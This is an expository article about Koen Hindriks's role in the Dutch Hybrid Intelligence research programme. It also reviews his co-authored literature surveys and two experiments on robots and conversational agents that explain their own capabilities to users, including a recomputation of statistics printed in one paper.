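# Koen Hindriks and the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence programme

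## The Hybrid Intelligence programme and Hindriks's place in it

Koen Hindriks is professor of social artificial intelligence at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU). He heads a group there that works on social robots, which interact with people through speech, gesture and other social signals, and conversational agents, which converse with people by text or speech. He also takes part in Hybrid Intelligence, a ten-year Dutch research programme on AI that works with people instead of replacing them. The programme began with six universities and a government grant of 19 million euros. Frank van Harmelen, a computer scientist also at VU, leads it.

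### The grant and the consortium

Gravitation (*Zwaartekracht* in Dutch), a government scheme of long-term grants for research consortia, funds Hybrid Intelligence. The Ministry of Education, Culture and Science asked the Dutch Research Council (NWO) to run the selection (University of Groningen, 2019). Dialogic's *Evaluatie van het Zwaartekrachtprogramma*, an evaluation commissioned by NWO, reports that 38 consortia received 850 million euros over six rounds between 2012 and 2023. The average was roughly 22 million euros per consortium, and Hybrid Intelligence received a little less than that.

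The Hybrid Intelligence programme was awarded 19.0 million euros, according to the full list of the 2019 awards in Utrecht University's *Utrecht represented on all six Gravitation awards for groundbreaking research*. Groningen gave the same figure, and Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* (2019) gives 19 million. The six amounts on Utrecht's list add up to 113.5 million euros, which agrees with the total of some 113 million in Delft Design for Values' *DDfV Researchers Co-Applicants in Two New NWO Gravitation Programmes* (2019). Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched* gives 20 million over ten years, a common rounding that van Harmelen also uses.

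Most of the money probably goes on junior researchers. *Hybrid Intelligence*, a set of undated slides by van Harmelen from about the programme's fifth year, lists 50 faculty members and three cohorts of doctoral students and postdocs: 30 people for 2020 to 2023, 20 more for 2023 to 2026, and 25 whom the centre was about to hire for 2025 to 2028. If the grant paid for those 75 posts and nothing else, each would cost about 250,000 euros. This is a rough estimate, since the universities may well add their own money. The programme consists of many individual research projects under a common heading, and a professor can take part by working with one or two of the people on them.

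The Hybrid Intelligence Centre's six founding universities are VU Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft, and the universities of Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, according to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*. This presumably explains why van Harmelen's slides list seven universities and the grant announcements list six. NWO awarded the ten-year grant in August 2019, but van Harmelen dates the launch to 2020 in an interview, Ammodo's *Frank van Harmelen*, so the funding should last until 2029 or 2030.

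### What the programme studies

VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence* defines hybrid intelligence as human and machine intelligence combined in a way that expands what people can do instead of replacing them. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), which has Hindriks among its 26 authors, adds the requirement that the combination reach goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone. A program that only lets an office worker finish sooner would meet the first definition but could easily fail the second.

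One of the centre's case studies illustrates the problem. Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam, bought its surgeons a robotic microscope with a movable arm, voice recognition and instrument tracking. In 2020 the plastic surgeon Dalibor Vasilic called the possibilities endless. Two years later, in a conversation that van Harmelen quotes on his slides, Vasilic complained that he had to adapt to the machine because it did not adapt to him, and that it had no idea what he was going to do next. Despite its capabilities, the microscope had no model of the surgeon's plan, so it could not act as a partner in the operation.

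The programme divides its work into four research lines. Collaborative hybrid intelligence is about building agents that work in synergy with people, with each side aware of the other's strengths and limitations. Adaptive hybrid intelligence is about systems that can cope with changes in their surroundings or in the team of people and machines. Responsible hybrid intelligence makes ethical and legal concerns part of a system's design and operation from the start. Explainable hybrid intelligence is about people and agents explaining to each other what is happening, what they want to achieve and how they could achieve it together.

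VU Amsterdam motivates these lines by arguing that current AI is better than people at many pattern-recognition tasks but short on general world knowledge, common sense and the four qualities the lines are named after. The claim about world knowledge has held up poorly since large language models arrived. The claim about collaboration matters more for the programme. A system can know a great deal and still leave its user unsure what it can do.

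In practice the lines overlap. Van Harmelen's slides include a 2022 experiment by Verma and Acar in which software agents learned to cooperate in a game called Space Canons. One agent learned from the game score alone. Another received rewards from people for cooperating, and a third learned from examples of human cooperation by inferring what the players seemed to be aiming for. Rewards from people worked best and the game score worst. This is research on both collaboration and adaptation, and the two are hard to separate. The experiments Hindriks co-authored on agents that tell people what they can do also overlap two lines. An agent that describes its own limits is explaining itself and also making its partner aware of those limits, which the collaborative line requires.

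### Who leads it

Six people applied for the grant, with van Harmelen as the main applicant. His co-applicants were Maarten de Rijke and Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam, Catholijn Jonker of TU Delft, Rineke Verbrugge of Groningen, and Piek Vossen, who is also a professor at VU. They cover a wide range of subjects. Welling is a professor of machine learning, Verbrugge of logic and cognition, and Vossen of computational lexicology, the study of word meaning by computer.

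These six applicants are almost certainly also the programme's principal investigators. Amsterdam Data Science, a network of researchers in the city, called van Harmelen, de Rijke and Welling principal investigators, and quoted van Harmelen as saying that four of the six principal investigators were active in the network. Four of the six applicants work at the two Amsterdam universities, which is consistent with van Harmelen's count. Jonker describes herself in *Research Projects & Programmes* as a co-principal investigator and therefore a member of the programme's executive board.

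In its list of awards, Utrecht University named the six applicants and three "research leaders", Frank Dignum, Linda van der Gaag and Henry Prakken, "amongst others". All three research leaders were at Utrecht, so the university was evidently picking out its own staff, and we can conclude very little from Hindriks's absence among them. His absence from the six applicants is more informative, because both Utrecht and Groningen printed those names in full.

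### Hindriks's position and background

*Machines with social skills*, a VU Amsterdam page about Hindriks's research, calls him "a participant" in Hybrid Intelligence, which it describes as the largest AI research project in Dutch history. This is the university's only description of his role in the programme. His VU Amsterdam staff profile, *prof. dr. Koen Hindriks*, lists his chair and his position as head of the Social AI Lab but does not mention the programme. Neither the grant announcements nor the university's pages say that he holds an office in it. His name is on the research agenda, but its 26 authors are listed alphabetically, so the order does not indicate his role.

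Van Harmelen's slides give more detail about what Hindriks does there. In the section on applications and case studies, his name appears on three slides: one on hybrid intelligence in the classroom, one on children's cancer care and one on the children's hospital. I would not infer a formal title from that, since a name on a slide may mean only that Hindriks supplied the pictures. Still, the slides link him to the programme's work trying out robots with children, which fits the rest of his career.

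Hindriks came to this work from agent technology, the branch of AI that builds programs that can pursue goals on their own and coordinate with other programs or people. He took a master's degree in computing science at Groningen and a doctorate at Utrecht, then became an associate professor in the Interactive Intelligence section at Delft, the field in which Jonker holds her chair. TU Delft's *Koen V. Hindriks*, a biography from his time there, lists more than 150 papers on agent technology and a role as theme leader at the Delft Robotics Institute, so his interest in robots predates his move to Amsterdam. By May 2020 he was a full professor at VU and head of its social AI group, according to IO+'s *This is how science is going to make the robot more social* (2020).

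Hindriks told VU Amsterdam that he combines cognitive agent technology, the subject of his earlier work, with dual process theory. This psychological theory, popularised by Daniel Kahneman, separates fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). Hindriks wants to use both the technology and the theory as guidelines for machines that are aware of their social situation. He aims to build what he calls a Social Interaction Architecture, general software for a personal assistant that could run on anything from a robot to a smartphone. A conversation plausibly needs both kinds of processing, because a robot has to react at once to a pause or a puzzled look and also work out what the other person is trying to get done.

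Hindriks also has, or has had, a commercial interest in the subject. In his lecture slides, *Hello, SIR*, he introduces himself as co-founder of the company Interactive Robotics. His current profile at VU Amsterdam does not list the company among his outside activities, which are a post as director of Ex Machina in Utrecht and work for a speakers' agency, both since November 2018. According to the same profile, a distinctive part of his research is evaluating social AI in real settings, for example with robots that help customers in shops decide what to buy.

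The work with children was under way before NWO announced the grant. Hindriks co-authored a study of how a child and a robot get acquainted, with M. Ligthart as lead author. It came out in May 2019, three months before the announcement, and Akata and colleagues cite it as an early example of reusable patterns for hybrid systems. The researchers identified five such patterns for a first meeting, including open and closed questions and turn-taking choreographed in advance. In an evaluation with 75 children aged 8 to 11, some of the robot's behaviours worked substantially better than others.

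In his slides, van Harmelen uses a later experiment, by Ligthart and colleagues in 2022, as an example of long-term collaboration. It dealt with the novelty effect, in which children enjoy a robot at first and then lose interest. Forty-six children aged 8 to 10 each had five 15-minute conversations with a robot over two months, and the researchers examined whether personalising the conversations kept the children engaged. They measured whether the children wanted to continue, how much they disclosed about themselves, and how positive or negative their emotions were.

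### The projects with his name on them

Hindriks's recent publications include two collaborations with junior researchers on the programme's themes. The author lists alone do not establish whether he supervised these researchers or which grant funded the work.

The better documented of the two is with Merle Reimann, who did her doctorate at VU. She studied how a robot or conversational agent can make its abilities clear to a user during the conversation, which researchers call capability communication. KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, describes her doctoral subject more broadly in *Merle Mirjam Reimann* as dialogue management in human-robot interaction, meaning the part of a system that decides what it says or does next. She published two papers with Hindriks in 2025, *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) and *Transparent Conversational Agents*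 (Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues, 2025). Florian Kunneman of Utrecht and Catharine Oertel of TU Delft co-authored both. Gabriel Skantze and Iolanda Leite of KTH also co-authored the first, and Reimann has since moved to KTH as a postdoc under Leite. VU, Utrecht and Delft are all founding members of the consortium, so this is at least the kind of cooperation between universities that a Gravitation grant is meant to encourage.

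The other collaboration, with Saloni Singh, concerns creative work to which a person and an AI system both contribute. It led to a 2025 literature review, *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity*, which Singh and Hindriks wrote with Dirk Heylen and Kim Baraka.

Hindriks's documented projects concern dialogue and transparency and, with Singh, also creative collaboration. None of them is about value-aware agents, meaning agents that take the values and norms of the people they serve into account when they act. Other researchers in the consortium are more clearly connected to this subject. Jonker describes a project by Birna van Riemsdijk, who also co-wrote the research agenda, on electronic partners that adapt their behaviour to people's norms and values. Van Riemsdijk wanted to develop a way of reasoning, part logic and part quantitative, that would let such a partner establish how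 far it can guarantee to follow a norm, and decide what to do in the exceptional case where it cannot or should not follow it. But even that project was funded separately, by a personal NWO grant known as a Vidi, and was not part of Hybrid Intelligence.

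## Reviews of research on robot dialogue and creative work with AI

The Hybrid Intelligence programme paid, at least in part, for two literature reviews that Hindriks co-wrote, one on robot dialogue and one on creative work with AI. *A Survey on Dialogue Management in Human-Robot Interaction* (Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the Hybrid Intelligence Centre "(partially) funded" the research. In the creativity review, Singh and colleagues name the centre as their funder without that qualification, and both papers give the same grant number. Hindriks and his three co-authors on the dialogue review all screened abstracts independently, and he and his three co-authors on the creativity review shared the second round of screening.

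### What a dialogue manager does

The dialogue manager decides what a system says or does next. It sits between a module that interprets the user's words and a module that puts the reply into words. Reimann and colleagues use a standard definition that gives it four functions: keeping track of the context, using that context to interpret what the user says, choosing what to say next and when, and coordinating with the rest of the system, such as a robot's camera or arm.

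Suppose someone asks a robot for the red cup when there are two on the table. The dialogue manager compares the request with what the camera has detected, finds two matches and asks, "The one next to the kettle?" The person answers, "No, the other one." That answer makes sense only with the question, so the manager needs the stored context to work out which cup the person wants. It then passes the goal to the arm, and the robot might say what it is about to do so that the person can still stop it.

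Developers have built dialogue managers in three ways. In a handcrafted system, experts write the rules. The simplest version is a fixed map of states, where each answer leads to the next question. Some more flexible versions have slots (which object, which room) that the user can fill in any order. Others use a model of the user, the surroundings or the conversation so far. The robot behaves predictably, but the experts have to foresee every situation.

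A data-driven system, which Reimann and colleagues call probabilistic, learns its rules from examples or from trial and error. One popular method treats what the user wants as a hidden state. The system assigns a probability to each possibility, updates the probabilities after every utterance and picks the action with the best expected result. Designers typically reward the system for finishing a task and penalise it slightly for each extra question. In an invented example, fetching the wrong cup carries a penalty of 10, and asking a question that settles the matter carries a penalty of 1. A robot that is 70% sure which cup the user wants should ask, because fetching it has an expected penalty of 3. At 95% the expected penalty drops to 0.5, so the robot should fetch the cup.

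Hybrid systems combine the two. In one, hand-written states controlled whose turn it was to speak, with help from a neural network.

### Robot dialogue before language models

Reimann and colleagues ran three sets of database searches, which returned 1,662 results. After removing duplicates and filtering by keyword, they screened 753 abstracts and ended up with 68 papers. To be included, a paper had to describe a complete dialogue manager in a physical robot, be at least four pages long and date from 2005 or later.

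Of the 68 papers, 45 used handcrafted dialogue managers, 12 used probabilistic ones and 11 used hybrids. Handcrafted managers accounted for 17 of the 23 papers from 2006 to 2010, and hybrids became more popular from 2016. None of the papers relied purely on end-to-end learning, where a single model learns the whole path from input to reply, but this is weak evidence about the field because Reimann and colleagues excluded studies in which one model runs the entire interaction.

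Developers had good reasons to write rules by hand. Conversations between people and robots are expensive to record, and data from one robot may not carry over to another with a different body. In 58 of the 68 papers, the robots also had a job to do, such as delivering things or guiding visitors, and unpredictable behaviour is a bigger problem in such jobs than stilted conversation.

Only 35 of the papers reported user studies, with an average of 21 participants, and just three of those studies took place outside the lab. Another 17 papers only described how an interaction might go. Researchers also measured different things, and some did not report how long the conversations lasted, so it is hard to tell from these papers which kind of dialogue manager works best.

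Reimann and colleagues also found that developers had no common off-the-shelf system to build on, that robots needed better memory to avoid repeating themselves over weeks of contact, and that few papers discussed how a robot's appearance affected the conversation. A robot that looks human leads people to expect human conversation, and they get frustrated when it falls short. The review therefore recommends that robots be as transparent as possible about their conversational abilities. Reimann and Hindriks later studied this problem in an experiment with a restaurant robot.

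### What language models changed

The counts describe the field no later than July 2023, when Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2023) posted a preprint with the same 68 papers and totals as the journal version of June 2024. In both versions they suggested that large language models could ease the shortage of data, but warned that these models still had trouble with awareness of their surroundings and with a robot's sensors and motors.

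Research on robots that run on language models then grew quickly. Wang, Xu and colleagues (*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026) found 86 such studies published since 2021, with most of the growth in 2024 and 2025. That is more than Reimann and colleagues found for a much longer period, but the comparison is rough because the two teams used different criteria.

*Latent-IM* (2026) explains that a language model can now produce a reply directly from the conversation history, without a separate record of the state or a separate rule for choosing the next move. In a typical example, from *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), developers connected a small, fast Gemini model to speech recognition and robot controls, and stored the conversation in a buffer that they cleared between participants. Nobody had to write out the possible conversations in advance or collect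 thousands of examples from that robot.

Later papers mostly support the warning about surroundings. In *Towards Multimodal Social Conversations with Robots*, Janssens and Belpaeme (2025) argued that robots could now talk about almost anything but made too little use of visual information, and proposed models that process images as well as text. *The World According to a Social Robot* (2026) describes a robot that uses visual information about the scene in its dialogue, but leaves body language and visual memory to future work. Wang and colleagues also list slow responses, unreliable understanding and poor turn-taking among the remaining problems. When several people are in the room, a robot may fail to detect whether anyone is talking to it.

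Reimann and colleagues recommended hybrids for complex dialogue, and this recommendation is less dated than their counts. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a training system for child helpline volunteers that combines a language model with hand-written rules about a simulated child's beliefs, desires and intentions. The rules keep the conversation on its teaching goals, and the language model made it more believable. Hindriks worked on a hybrid of this newer kind with Malnatsky, Wang and colleagues in *Dialogic Learning in Child-Robot Interaction*, which is about generating personalised educational content for conversations between children and robots. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) still uses a smaller trained model to manage a robot's conversation with a group, because it gives developers more control, though the project had to work around the small size of robot datasets.

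### How people and AI systems create together

Singh and colleagues reviewed systems that contribute ideas to creative work instead of only carrying out instructions. One example is Cobbie, a small robot that sketches on paper with a designer. The designer decides when to hand over the pen and where Cobbie may draw. Cobbie's additions are meant to lead the designer to new ideas.

The review covers only papers on artistic tasks, from music and painting to game design, that include some evaluation of the system. Singh and colleagues last searched the databases in January 2024 for English-language papers from 2015 to 2023.

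| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search of three databases | 2,668 |
| Removing duplicates | 2,130 |
| Removing short papers and other publication types | 1,732 |
| First screening of titles and abstracts, by one person | 622 |
| Second screening, by at least two people per paper | 254 |
| Adding 41 papers from a computational creativity conference | 295 |
| Reading the full texts | 62 |

They then sorted the 62 papers along six design dimensions:

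- The creative task, such as music, visual art or literature.
- The phase of the creative process. Generating ideas was by far the most common (49 papers), and only 5 papers dealt with clarifying the problem at the start.
- Proactive behaviour, meaning that the system acts without being asked. It did so in 29 papers and not in the other 33.
- User control. In 18 papers users could change or remove anything the AI contributed, in 16 they had limited influence, and in 28 they had none.
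- Embodiment. In 50 papers the system had neither a physical nor a virtual body.
- The type of AI model: a large language model, another kind of neural network, or neither.

Singh and colleagues drew 24 design considerations from the user studies in these papers. Several concern reflection. A system should get people to put their thoughts into words, for instance by having them compare their own mental summary of a text with one the AI wrote. Others are about keeping users in charge by letting them edit output, choose between suggestions and give or withhold approval. A system should also make its role clear, explain unexpected actions and keep the quality of its contributions consistent.

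Singh and colleagues suggest deliberate pauses so that a system seems to be thinking, because users of one writing tool saw it as more of a teammate when it waited before contributing. But a pause added only for appearance is hard to reconcile with their advice on transparency.

### Control against initiative

The review's main finding is that high user control goes with greater satisfaction, trust and sense of ownership. The evidence on ownership is fairly direct. People who had the final edit of an AI-assisted text felt that it was more their own, and in a study of a tool for making mood boards, 8 of 16 participants mentioned without prompting that they liked having the decisions left to them. Some users would have given up part of a tool's expressive range for more control. The evidence on trust is weaker, since most of it concerns whether users understood what the system was doing, not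 whether they could overrule it. One of the main sources on control, a 2024 paper by Legaspi and colleagues on people's sense of agency, also falls outside the publication dates the review set out to cover.

Some people welcomed unprompted suggestions from proactive systems, but others resented changes that went against what they had in mind. Shared initiative seems to have stopped some novices from giving up on a drawing. In one writing study, people who saw the system as a source of proposals liked its ideas, while those who saw it as a faster way to type found them distracting. Singh and colleagues conclude that a system should adapt its initiative to the situation, which is difficult. One team proposed that a storytelling robot speak up only when a child seems lost or has been silent for a long time, but another study found that timing alone was not enough to tell whether a user was uncertain.

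A system can take the initiative and still leave the user in control, for example by proposing a change and waiting for permission. Initiative and control conflict when the system acts on its own idea and the user cannot undo the result. In improvised music or dance, this loss of control may be the point, and full control would spoil the exercise. More control can also have drawbacks. Wang and colleagues warn that users who program a robot in great detail may come to see it as a tool and think it less intelligent.

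### How much weight the creativity review can bear

One person did the first screening, which removed 1,110 papers. In *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022) cite a trial in which single reviewers missed an average of 13% of relevant studies and pairs missed 3%, and a review in which single reviewers missed a median of 5%. If the single-reviewer rates applied here, the screening would have missed between three and nine relevant papers, in addition to the 62 included. The true number could be higher, because the rates come mostly from medicine, and deciding whether a task is "open-ended" and creative takes more judgment than deciding whether a trial tested a certain drug.

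Missing a handful of papers may or may not affect a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites one analysis in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six cases, and another in which it changed nothing. The last step is probably a bigger concern, because it removed almost four fifths of the papers and the lead reviewer, who read the 295 full texts, discussed only conflicts and doubtful cases with the others.

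Even with a perfect selection of papers, the link between control and satisfaction would not show that one causes the other. The 62 papers describe different systems, tasks and users, and Singh and colleagues did not pool the results into a single estimate. Systems without user control were often built for improvisation, so a difference in satisfaction could come from the task. The search window also closed before most current language models appeared. *Social Robots as Creative Partners* (2026) compares a brainstorming robot that runs on a language model with one that a hidden person operates, and reports promising results for the language model. People's wish to make the final decision has probably changed less than the quality of the suggestions. Testing whether control affects satisfaction would require varying the amount of control while keeping the system and the task the same. Cobbie's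 designers made a similar comparison to test the effect of the robot's body, using a version without one.

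## Experiments on agents that tell people what they can do

People who meet an unfamiliar robot cannot tell how much of their speech it will understand. Because people have little experience with robots, their expectations often come from popular culture, as Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa argued in *Perceived robot capability* (2015). A robot in an airport does not come with a manual, and two robots with the same body can run quite different software. People who overestimate a robot ask for things it cannot do, and the conversation breaks down, while those who underestimate it never find out about useful functions.

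Reimann's doctoral work with Hindriks tested a remedy called capability communication, in which the agent tells the user what it can and cannot do. This is meant to provide transparency, so that the user can understand what the system is doing and why. Transparency should also improve the user's mental model of how the system works and what it can do. Reimann and colleagues had already recommended this kind of openness in their review of dialogue management. Even earlier, in 2017, Hindriks co-wrote a paper with Ligthart on managing expectations in conversations between children and robots.

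Reimann and Hindriks published two papers in 2025, each reporting an experiment on agents that tell people what they can do. Both papers acknowledge at least partial funding from the Hybrid Intelligence Centre.

### The restaurant robot

For *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, Reimann and colleagues recruited 120 people to play guests in a fictional restaurant in a kitchen laboratory at KTH. The waiter was ARI, a humanoid robot 1.6 metres tall, which showed guests to a table and took their orders without a hidden operator. Google's Dialogflow software transcribed each utterance and classified it as a request for a seat, an order, an attempt to clear up a misunderstanding, or something else. GPT-4 then wrote the reply. The researchers excluded six people because of technical problems and one because of an incomplete questionnaire, leaving 113.

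Each guest had three conversations with the same version of the robot. In the first, they behaved as they would in a restaurant. In the second, they imagined arriving very hungry after a stressful day, and in the third, they also ordered for two friends, one vegan and one gluten intolerant.

The paper illustrates the three versions with an invented example. The robot asks how many people are in the party, and the speech recognition returns "Mirchi". The baseline robot apologises for not catching the answer and repeats the question. The reactive robot says that its speech recognition failed and that it understood "Mirchi", then asks again for the number of people. Before its first question, the proactive robot explains that it will seat the guest and take the order, and that it may have trouble understanding, in which case the guest should repeat the information. It adds that it can handle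 small questions but works best if the guest follows its lead. When it hears "Mirchi", it gives the same apology as the baseline robot.

Guests rated the robot after the first conversation and again after the third. The main analysis uses only the first set of ratings, because guests already knew the questions the second time. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Rating | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
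|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.34 (0.89) | 3.49 (0.90) | 3.93 (0.73) |
| Ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.74 (0.83) | 3.88 (0.63) | 3.87 (0.71) |
| Willingness to use again (1 to 5) | 3.48 (0.93) | 3.69 (1.09) | 4.00 (1.05) |
| Trust in performance (1 to 7) | 4.59 (0.97) | 4.74 (0.88) | 4.83 (1.20) |

Guests enjoyed the proactive robot more than the baseline robot and were more willing to use it again, but their ratings of ease of use and trust did not differ significantly. The reactive robot did no better than the baseline on any of the four ratings, and the overall comparison between the reactive and proactive robots was not significant. The experiment therefore supports explaining capabilities in advance over not explaining them, but does not show that this works better than explaining them after a problem.

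Guests also spoke differently to the proactive robot:

| Behaviour | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per utterance, first conversation | 3.92 | 3.89 | 4.63 |
| Words per utterance, second conversation | 6.04 | 6.94 | 7.72 |
| Words per utterance, third conversation | 6.92 | 7.51 | 8.15 |
| One-word replies | 10.64% | 13.29% | 7.69% |
| Utterances that gave information | 8% | 8% | 14% |
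| Utterances that asked for information | 13% | 13% | 16% |
| Direct requests for food | 20% | 18% | 15% |

One guest of the baseline robot said only "Pizza", while a guest of the proactive robot explained that a friend was vegan and gluten-free and asked what there was for them. Reimann and colleagues interpret this difference as a more conversational style in the proactive group, which seems right. They also count more different words in that group (620 against 548), but people who say more normally use more different words.

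### A discrepancy in the printed statistics

The paper reports that willingness to use the robot again differed significantly between the baseline and proactive groups, with F = 1.48 and p below 0.05. Those numbers are incompatible, because an F of 1.48 gives a p of about 0.23 for groups of this size. F compares the difference between groups with the spread within them, and it would have to reach about 4 here for p to drop below 0.05.

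The averages and standard deviations are enough to recompute it. The paper's counts of participants by experience with robots add up to 40 people in the baseline group, 36 in the reactive group and 37 in the proactive group. For two groups, F is the squared difference between the averages, divided by the pooled variance times (1/n₁ + 1/n₂). For willingness that is 0.52² / (0.979 × 0.0520), or about 5.3, with a p of about 0.024. Doing the same for the other ratings suggests where the printed values came from:

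| Rating | Printed F | Recomputed, baseline and proactive | Recomputed, reactive and proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 5.15 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Willingness to use again | 1.48 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Ease of use | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Trust in performance | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.13 |

All four printed values are close to those for the reactive and proactive groups, and rounding could explain the small gaps. Most likely someone copied the F values from the wrong comparison, but that does not explain the p of 0.56 printed for trust, which fits neither comparison.

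The result for willingness is only just significant after correction. Reimann and colleagues corrected for running four tests, and the same correction raises the recomputed p from 0.024 to 0.048. Correcting for all twelve comparisons among the three groups would raise it to about 0.10. The result for enjoyment is much stronger than it appears in the paper. Its recomputed p is about 0.002, it remains significant under either correction, and the difference is fairly large, at about 0.7 standard deviations.

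These F values come from the preprint that Reimann and colleagues posted in February 2025, which has one listed version and no correction. The abstract in the conference proceedings is the same as the preprint's. It contains no F values and does not mention willingness to use the robot again, so its claim about enjoyment is unaffected.

The groups also differed in their experience with social robots, and recomputing F does not correct for this. Only 3 of the 37 people in the proactive group said they were not at all familiar with social robots, compared with 11 of 40 in the baseline group and 13 of 36 in the reactive group. Within the proactive group, ratings rose with experience, except among the three people who called themselves extremely familiar with robots. Having so few beginners may therefore have raised that group's average rating somewhat.

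### The recipe agent

In *Transparent Conversational Agents*, Reimann and colleagues tested whether people form a more accurate mental model of an agent when it tells them what it can do. They analysed data from 52 people after excluding four because of technical difficulties. Each person had three spoken conversations with an agent that helped them find a recipe. The agent showed recipes on a screen and had no robot body.

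The agent filtered a database by ingredients, diet, cuisine, cooking time and so on. Hand-written conversation patterns determined its next move, and GPT-4o-mini reworded the reply to sound less static. When the baseline agent failed to understand something, it said so and asked the user to repeat it. The other agent explained more in three situations:

- If it understood a request that did not fit that point in the conversation, it said what it had understood and what it had expected.
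- If it did not recognise the request at all, it referred to the user's words and asked for a rephrasing, drawing on a list of its real functions.
- If the user added three ingredients one at a time, it mentioned once that they could add several together.

In one conversation, a user asked for pasta, then for vegetarian recipes, then for cheese. The agent told them they could give several preferences at once. The user then did so, asking for tomato-based sauces with basil. This left no matching recipes, so the agent asked them to drop a preference.

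To measure mental models, the researchers first asked 50 people online to guess which of 22 functions such an agent would have. They then chose six functions for the experiment, four that the agent had and two that it lacked, including some that many people had guessed and some that few had. After every conversation, participants said for each function whether they knew or thought the agent could do it, knew or thought it could not, or did not know. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I do not know" 0, so a perfect mental model scored 6.

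The paper gives the average scores and the number of "I do not know" answers. The averages are consistent with two groups of 26, each giving 468 answers over the three questionnaires, which is enough to work out how many answers were right and wrong.

| Measure | Baseline | Capability communication |
|---|---|---|
| Average score after first conversation | 2.65 | 2.38 |
| Average score after second conversation | 3.00 | 2.46 |
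| Average score after third conversation | 3.69 | 3.73 |
| Right answers, all three questionnaires | 315 | 316 |
| Wrong answers | 72 | 93 |
| "I do not know" | 81 | 59 |

Telling people what the agent could do did not make their mental models measurably more accurate. None of the differences in score was significant (p = 0.70, 0.51 and 0.70). Both groups improved significantly over time and by almost the same amount. On a separate measure of error, the capability group improved by 2.35 points and the baseline group by 2.31. Some of this learning may come from the questionnaire, because people asked whether an agent can filter by season may well try it next time.

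The groups gave practically the same number of right answers, but the capability group gave more wrong answers and fewer "I do not know" answers. Most of the difference in "I do not know" answers concerned the two functions that the agent lacked. The extra explanations may have made people more willing to guess without making them better at it. The difference in "I do not know" answers was not significant (p = 0.45) and could easily be due to chance, but an increase in wrong answers would be a bad result for a method meant to correct false expectations.

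Perceived conversation quality did not differ either (p = 0.56 after the first conversation and 0.84 after the third). People with more accurate mental models rated the conversation differently, but accuracy explained only 9% of the variation in ratings.

The capability group used longer sentences, averaging 5.61 words against 4.80, a difference Reimann and colleagues report as significant. They conclude that these users communicated more efficiently. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the drop in requests per conversation, from 17.29 to 13.92, was not significant (p = 0.27).

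After the last conversation, participants also explained their answers, and all four authors, including Hindriks, sorted the explanations into categories. Agreement between raters ranged from fair to substantial before they discussed their differences. By far the most common reason, given in 148 explanations, was that participants had or had not noticed a function during the conversations. Another 29 explanations mentioned a deliberate test. One participant assumed that the agent could filter by season because the questionnaire asked about it.

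### Comparing the two experiments

The recipe agent mostly explained itself after something had gone wrong, so it was more like the reactive waiter than the proactive one. Neither the recipe agent nor the reactive waiter was rated significantly better than its baseline. People clearly enjoyed the proactive waiter more, which explained itself at the start, but nobody has yet tested whether it improves their mental models. The restaurant study asked guests whether they understood the robot's behaviour, but the paper reports no ratings for that question.

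The null results are also weaker evidence than they look. The recipe study's sample size was calculated for an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, but reliably detecting a difference of that size between two separate groups takes about 200 people. With 52, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. After the third conversation, the data are compatible with capability communication raising or lowering the score by up to about 1.2 points, where getting one function right instead of wrong is worth 2 points.

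The only result the experiments share is longer utterances. In the recipe study, this is partly because the agent told people to combine their requests. The statistical tests may also overstate the evidence. Given the spread in the restaurant data, the first-conversation difference of 0.7 words would not be significant if each guest counted once, so the test probably treated every utterance as a separate observation. A few talkative guests could then have a large influence. The recipe study may have the same weakness, since an ordinary t-test gives a p of about 0.16 if the reported spread is across people.

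Reimann and colleagues point out that people learn an agent's capabilities by using it, with or without explanations. Telling people what an agent can do is therefore most valuable in one-off encounters, such as asking a robot for directions in an airport. Both experiments were short, with three conversations in one setting, so we can't tell from them whether a regular user would tire of hearing the same introduction. The most experienced guests of the proactive robot gave low ratings, which might be an early sign of that, but there were only three such guests.

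### Speech recognition failures

The software could not recognise about a tenth of the utterances in the restaurant, not counting those the robot did not pick up at all. The researchers checked videos of ten randomly chosen conversations per condition and found seven misunderstandings with the reactive robot, five with the proactive robot and three with the baseline, so bad luck may have lowered the reactive robot's ratings.

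The reactive robot's design probably hurt it too. It explained itself only when it detected a problem, so it gave no help when it heard nothing. It also drew attention to errors that did not matter. When a hungry guest asked it to be quick, the transcript ended with the stray words "find 500". The robot agreed to hurry but then asked the guest to clarify those words. The baseline robot might have ignored them. Eight of the eleven people who complained about speech recognition had used the reactive robot.

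The explanations may still have helped when a conversation went badly. In the five lowest-rated interactions in each condition, guests got their complete order all five times with the reactive robot, four times with the proactive robot and twice with the baseline. When the robot did not hear them, guests of the proactive robot knew to repeat themselves, though they were often visibly annoyed, while baseline guests looked confused and waited. These numbers are very small, and the robot could hear guests more easily in a quiet kitchen laboratory, with a researcher watching from the next room, than it could in a real restaurant.

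Average results don't show most of these episodes. In *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!*, Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should also publish vignettes, which are short, detailed first-person accounts of interactions that went wrong. The Hybrid Intelligence Centre also partly funded this paper, but Hindriks is not an author. In one vignette, a supermarket robot recommended a wine but could only direct the customer to a general category that covered two shelves. The frustrated customer ignored the recommendation and picked another wine, although a count of completed recommendations would record the interaction as a success.

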